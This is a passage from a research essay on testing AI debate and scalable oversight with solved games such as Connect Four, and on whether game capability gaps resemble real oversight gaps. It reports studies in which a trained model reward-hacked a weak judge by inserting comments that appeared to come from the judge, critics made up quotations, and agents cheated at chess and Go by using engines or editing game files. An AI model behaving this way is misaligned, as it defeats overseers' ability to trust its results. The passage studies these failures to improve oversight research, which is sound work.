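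Branching is also a problem for prover-estimator debate because the bound on Bob's work includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims. The factor is 128 for two replies, about 15 million for seven and 10^75 for 81. Alice could present seven replies as a series of two-way choices, but each turn would then take up to three rounds.

These are worst cases, and a board game may be much easier for the honest debater because several replies often refute a false claim. If three of the seven do at every turn, random play succeeds about once in 4,800 debates instead of once in 282 million. A player who can search or recognise patterns will do far better than random. The lower bound of Li and colleagues also assumes that all the final questions are different, whereas many lines of a game lead to the same position. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much search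 an honest debater needs.

### A test on Connect Four positions

In Connect Four, an experimenter can vary branching and depth separately on one solved board, because each disc falls to the lowest empty square in its column. If 12 squares are empty, at most 12 plies remain. The player to move has two choices if those squares are in two columns, and six if they are spread over six columns. Böck's table has the exact value of every such position.

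| Empty squares | Where they are | Legal moves at the start | Orders in which players can fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two columns of six | 2 | 924 |
| 12 | Three columns of four | 3 | 34,650 |
| 12 | Four columns of three | 4 | 369,600 |
| 12 | Six columns of two | 6 | 7,484,400 |
| 8 | Four columns of two | 4 | 2,520 |
| 16 | Four columns of four | 4 | 63,063,000 |

Branching varies across the four rows with 12 empty squares, and depth varies across the three rows with four open columns. The same player moves next in every row.

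In each debate, the claim is "the player to move can force a win". The experimenter chooses positions so that the claim is true in half of them, and leaves out positions where an immediate win is available. One program defends the claim by playing the side to move, and a copy of it plays the other side. The judge only checks that the moves are legal and looks for four in a line. A draw counts against the claim. The position's exact value determines which side is honest.

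Both programs have the same limit on how many positions they can examine per move, first 10, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The main result for each row is the smallest limit at which the honest side wins at least 95% of debates. With 400 positions per row, the margin of error at that win rate is about two percentage points.

The experimenter should also record how many of the honest side's moves preserve its result at each turn. For a random player, choosing among six legal moves, three of them correct, is no harder than choosing between two, one of them correct. If the share of correct moves differs between rows, branching itself may explain little of a change in the win rate.

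Depth needs a similar check. Suppose the honest side makes a losing mistake on 5% of its moves and the opponent never lets it recover. It wins 81% of debates when it makes four moves and 66% when it makes eight. The win rate falls even though the moves are no harder, so the experimenter also has to compare the error rate per move.

Before play, each program gives a probability that the claim is true, to separate obfuscation from ordinary weakness. If the honest program is confident in the right answer and then loses, the loss is a case of obfuscation, because the program had the right answer but couldn't show that its opponent was wrong. If its answer was wrong from the start, it was too weak for the position.

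Two variations would bring the test closer to real oversight. Irving and colleagues warn that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, so the first variation gives the dishonest side ten times as much search. The second stops play after four plies and lets a judge with a two-ply search decide who is winning. In the full game the judge never errs, so every wrong verdict results from how the debaters played. When play stops early, the dishonest side can also win by reaching a position that the judge misreads.

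With a plain alpha-beta program, I expect the search needed to grow roughly as *b*^(*d*/2), far faster than the amount the judge has to read. A trained network might need much less search, which would suggest that debaters can find flaws without exploring most of the tree. Three depths are too few to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth, so the experiment would also need greater depths, using positions with more empty squares.

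No one seems to have published this test. Jones measured how the training compute needed for a given level of play grows with board size, and Nguyen and Ramanujan built trees with adjustable branching, but neither study involved a debate. Barnes and Christiano studied obfuscation with human debaters, on physics questions where they could not set the size of the argument tree. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question how many bits a judge needs when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models match the theory.

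## Judging whether a gap made in a game resembles a real one

A Connect Four experiment can measure how much search an honest debater needs. Whether its result applies to people overseeing AI systems depends on how closely the capability gap in the game resembles the gap between those people and the AI. Real oversight has at least six features that an ordinary board game lacks. Experimenters can add some of them to a game, but rarely by changing the board.

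| Feature of real oversight | Game setting that comes closest | Settings that do not create it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer lacks a concept | Teach a rule or some of the vocabulary only to the agent | Hidden squares, search limits |
| Nobody discovers an error | Keep the results from the overseer, and keep exact values out of training | Board size, branching factor, search limits |
| People disagree about the goal | Tell some overseers to judge moves by result and others by winning margin | Any change to the board, the search or what the overseer sees |
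| The gap differs by subject | Train the overseer on only some kinds of position | Board size |
| The overseer has prior beliefs | Tell the overseer how often the agent is right, or recruit people with strong opinions | Any change to the board, the search or what the overseer sees |
| The agent can act outside the task | Give the agent tools as well as moves | Any change to the board, the search or what the overseer sees |

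Experiments with text, code and mathematics give some idea of how much these features matter.

### Hidden text and missing skill

Outside games, the easiest gap to create is an information gap. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, then argued for opposing answers to a question about it. They could reveal short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose fiction so that judges could not rely on what they already knew, and in 91% of debates the judge's initial confidence was within five points of 50%.

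An information gap closes if the debaters show the judge enough of the story. An unlimited debate could reveal the whole text, so Michael and colleagues penalized judges slightly for each extra round. With a skill gap, the judge can have all the material and still not see which answer is right.

Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments should not rely only on hidden information, because superhuman AI will probably also exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. In their tests, debate had its clearest advantage over judges answering alone in the reading tasks, where the judge could not see the article. Debate beat a single adviser whether or not the text was hidden, but that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy to beat. When the adviser could choose its own side, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right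 or wrong.

A game that hides cards or squares therefore resembles the reading tasks, while one that limits the overseer's search is closer to tasks where nothing is hidden.

### Upgrading the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied skill gaps without hidden information. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect, and such labels could serve as rewards in training. For comparison, the judge also labelled each solution after hearing only the proposer's defence.

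The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over this single adviser. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.014 |
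| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.157 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving problems, but debate helped only the first. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result is another reason to measure judging separately from playing.

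It also shows that a language model, like a person, may fail to check a claim it is able to check, while a minimax program always checks as far as its search limit allows.

Elasky and colleagues then replaced the judge in the first pair with the debaters' own model and left the debates unchanged.

| | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |
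| Debate's advantage, from unrounded scores | 0.140 | 0.033 |

Debate's advantage shrank because the better judge needed less help, while the judge's score after a debate hardly changed. An experimenter who reported only the advantage at each gap size might wrongly conclude that debate had become less reliable.

Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions had a similar effect, raising its score with a single adviser to 0.774 and so cutting debate's advantage to 0.073. Part of the apparent effect of a capability gap can therefore come from the prompt, a problem that does not arise when the overseer is a search program.

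### Training against a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train the models on the judge's labels, so the debaters had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when a model does have that chance. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker judge's verdicts as rewards. The judge saw only the solution in one version, while in the other the model also wrote critiques and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

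| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two versions had similar peak accuracy but diverged as training went on. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model had learned tricks that the judge accepted, such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. When the judge also saw critiques, accuracy stayed near its peak.

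Kenton and colleagues could see the decline because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of training. Without them, nobody would have known when to stop training. A game experiment can reproduce this problem if the experimenter fixes the length of training in advance and uses the exact values only for grading afterwards.

In another test, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This is probably the closest a text experiment has come to a search limit. The weakened judge was easier to exploit, but letting the model answer the critique raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critique alone. This extra round had made no difference in preliminary tests with the normal judge, and rebuttals also added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The best oversight method may therefore depend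 on the size of the gap, so a game experiment should compare methods at several gap sizes.

With the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the experimenter restricts them. In a debate that consists only of game moves, a debater can't make a move longer or more emphatic, so success in that setting is weak evidence that a written debate would be safe from such tricks.

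The judge and the trained model also had similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues warn that a gap between people and superhuman AI may lead to different kinds of failure.

### Errors that the answer key misses

Outside games, even the experimenter's answer key can miss errors or be wrong. SWE-Bench uses automated tests to grade AI systems' fixes to problems in real software. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's finding that the software's maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass. While running debates on another coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between the written tasks and the tests, and compiled a corrected version.

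Many real overseers never find out whether they judged correctly. In a solved game, the experimenter knows the right answers but can keep them from the overseer. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate so that the judges could improve. Comparing overseers with and without this feedback would show how much a method depends on it.

### Concepts the overseer lacks

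Chess contains useful ideas that even the best human players have not discovered. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that did not appear in human games, and kept only those that another program could be taught. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four performed better than before.

An experimenter can create a simple version of this kind of gap by teaching only the agent the nim-sum rule or part of an invented vocabulary. A search limit does not create this kind of gap. Chess has a more natural version, but it differs from real oversight in two important ways.

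The grandmasters already understood chess extremely well, so they were able to learn the new concepts. An overseer further behind the agent may not be able to learn what it lacks. People can also test a chess concept they don't understand by playing out the position and seeing who wins, but a reviewer may have no comparable test for a new scientific method they don't understand.

### Judges with prior beliefs

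An overseer may already have an opinion about the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims before and after hearing arguments from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser assigned a side at random, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

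Mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it in only 39.5% of the sessions where the single adviser argued for the wrong one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models. The 507 human participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table shows some of the debate results.

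| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told what to believe | 50.3% | 60.1% |

The percentages for people match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. That is a significant improvement, but with so few answers the final accuracy is not clearly better than a coin toss. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance.

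The contrast in the paper's title is too strong. Most of the models started with far higher accuracy than the people, so they had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief that was false in half the cases into Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions, debate raised the model's accuracy by about ten points. But an instruction may not work like a belief that someone has held for years. A weak language model is therefore an uncertain substitute for a human overseer, and a search program with no beliefs is probably a worse one.

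### Expecting the agent to be right

People also have expectations about the AI system itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that experiments usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real overseer may assume that a capable system is right. In the paper's first study, 192 people judged answers from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was right most of the time. Its accuracy on these questions was 75%. Showing people arguments for both answers did not help overall, though it helped when the model was wrong.

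In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the version published in 2026, the researchers stress that they tested only simple oversight methods and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

The 35 players in the chess trial know that the unknown adviser is right only half the time, which is the limitation Recchia and colleagues describe. A second version could use advisers who are right 90% of the time, and tell the players so. If players then accept more of the false advice, expecting good advice has made them less careful. But this version would need 7,000 answers in total, instead of 1,400, to collect 700 answers to false advice.

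The way an argument is written can also bias a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on information from the opening. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

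None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. Liu and colleagues had also kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language-model judges and pushed none in the opposite direction, so the average effect of such rewriting may be smaller.

Written advice about a game can create these biases, but changing the board size, search limit or hidden squares cannot. An experimenter could write a plain argument and a jargon-filled argument for the same chess move, then use the exact values to measure how often each version leads players to accept a mistake.

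### Disputed goals and uneven knowledge

Chess players agree on what counts as checkmate, but people often disagree about what an AI system should do. An experimenter can create a disagreement by asking some overseers to judge Othello moves by the result and others by the winning margin, but each group still has an exact answer key, and the experimenter knows which one to use. Nobody has such a key for a dispute about values. Kenton and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when there is no objective answer. Neither they nor Elasky and colleagues tested this. Although the COVID-19 claims were controversial, they had been checked by experts against scientific papers, so they tested prior beliefs rather than disputed goals.

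Real gaps also differ by subject, and a person may know things that an otherwise stronger AI system does not. This can make an oversight method look better than it is. Suppose an overseer knows the answer to 40% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, so it is right 70% of the time alone. The agent is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the overseer answers the questions it knows and accepts the agent's answers to the rest, its accuracy is 85%. The pair does better than either alone, although the overseer has caught no errors on the questions it couldn't answer itself. If the agent's accuracy rises to 99%, the overseer's knowledge adds only 0.4 percentage points to the agent's accuracy.

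Recchia and colleagues think this strategy helps explain Bowman and colleagues' finding that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right.

In a game, an experimenter could create uneven knowledge by training the overseer on rook endings but not on queen endings. The most useful result would then be the overseer's accuracy on positions it could not judge alone.

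### Winning at chess and Go without playing well

In the formal model of a game, an agent can only make legal moves, but an AI agent with access to a computer can do much more. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often such agents cheat in ten kinds of task. In the board-game tasks, which use 30 chess and 20 Go positions, the agent starts with an advantage and has to beat an opponent described as another model's agent. The agent can also find ways to get help from a game engine or alter the game's files. *CHEATBENCH* counts any attempt to do either as cheating, even if it fails.

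| Agent | Board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |

The average includes a score for sycophancy, which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates to suit the user.

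An agent's behaviour in board games was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but had one of the highest averages for cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games and in all the business assignments.

The wording of the task also had a large effect on cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated another group's chess test, whose prompt said the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When they changed the stated aim to measuring its chess ability with other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, with 20 attempts per condition. They think the original wording set an impossible task and left the agents unsure what the researchers expected. The goal can therefore be unclear even in a game with fixed rules.

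Reminding agents to do their own work lowered GPT-6 Astra's average across all the tasks from 47% to 4%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. Phan and colleagues caution that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the researchers had planned.

Cheating would distort an oversight experiment because an overseer who sees only the moves cannot tell a strong player from one with an engine's help. Knowing each move's exact value does not help, since a good move has the same value whether the agent or an engine found it. The experimenter therefore needs a complete record of what the agent did, and should measure the agent's playing strength without access to outside help. To study how well overseers detect cheating, the experimenter could show the overseer part of that record and ask whether the agent won fairly.

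### The case for games

When Elasky and colleagues looked for benchmarks for a text experiment, they found that most were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. Kenton and colleagues think that a similar study had to limit its model's reasoning because the mathematics problems had become too easy. A solved game avoids both problems, because the experimenter can make the task harder by choosing positions that take more moves to win, and the labels stay exact.

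Games also make measurements easier to repeat. Measuring a difference between two conditions to within one percentage point takes about 12,000 independent verdicts per condition when accuracy is around 80%. A program can produce these automatically, while people who spend three minutes on each would need more than 600 hours per condition.

The third advantage is that results on small boards can predict results on larger ones, as they did in Hex. An experimenter could try the same for oversight by measuring an overseer's error rate on small boards, then recording a prediction for a larger board before testing it. But a trend across board sizes only supports predictions about other boards, because no known scale relates board size to a real setting such as a research laboratory.

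Games are most useful for testing how an oversight method works when the overseer and the agent differ in one known way. A method that fails in a simple game cannot work for every skill gap, so failures can be informative too. But the cause of a failure may be specific to games, such as the many possible replies that make some debate protocols impractical.

### A checklist for game results

1. How well did the overseer do without the method? The report should give its accuracy alone and with a single adviser at every setting. If the method's advantage shrinks only because the unaided overseer has improved, the method has not become less reliable.

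2. Could the overseer see the whole position? If not, the result supports a claim about missing information. A claim about missing skill needs a second test with everything visible.

3. Who or what was the overseer? A result with search programs applies to overseers that always check as far as they can. A claim about people needs human overseers, ideally some who begin with the wrong answer.

4. Did the agent learn from the overseer's verdicts? If not, the result says little about an agent that has had time to find the overseer's weaknesses. If so, the experimenter should have fixed the length of training without looking at the exact values.

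5. How often was the agent right, and did the overseer know? The acceptance rate for false claims matters more than overall accuracy, especially on positions that the overseer could not judge alone.

6. Could the agent do anything except make moves and arguments? If not, the result doesn't cover agents with tools. If so, someone has to check how the agent won.

7. How much did the overseer have to review? A test with one position at a time leaves out the volume of output that real reviewers face, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on extending human oversight to match it.

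8. Does the same method also come out ahead in other tasks with known answers, such as code or mathematics? If debate beats a single adviser in Connect Four but not in code, the claim should be limited to Connect Four. If it wins in all of them, the result may extend to other tasks with checkable answers, but disputes about goals would still need separate evidence.
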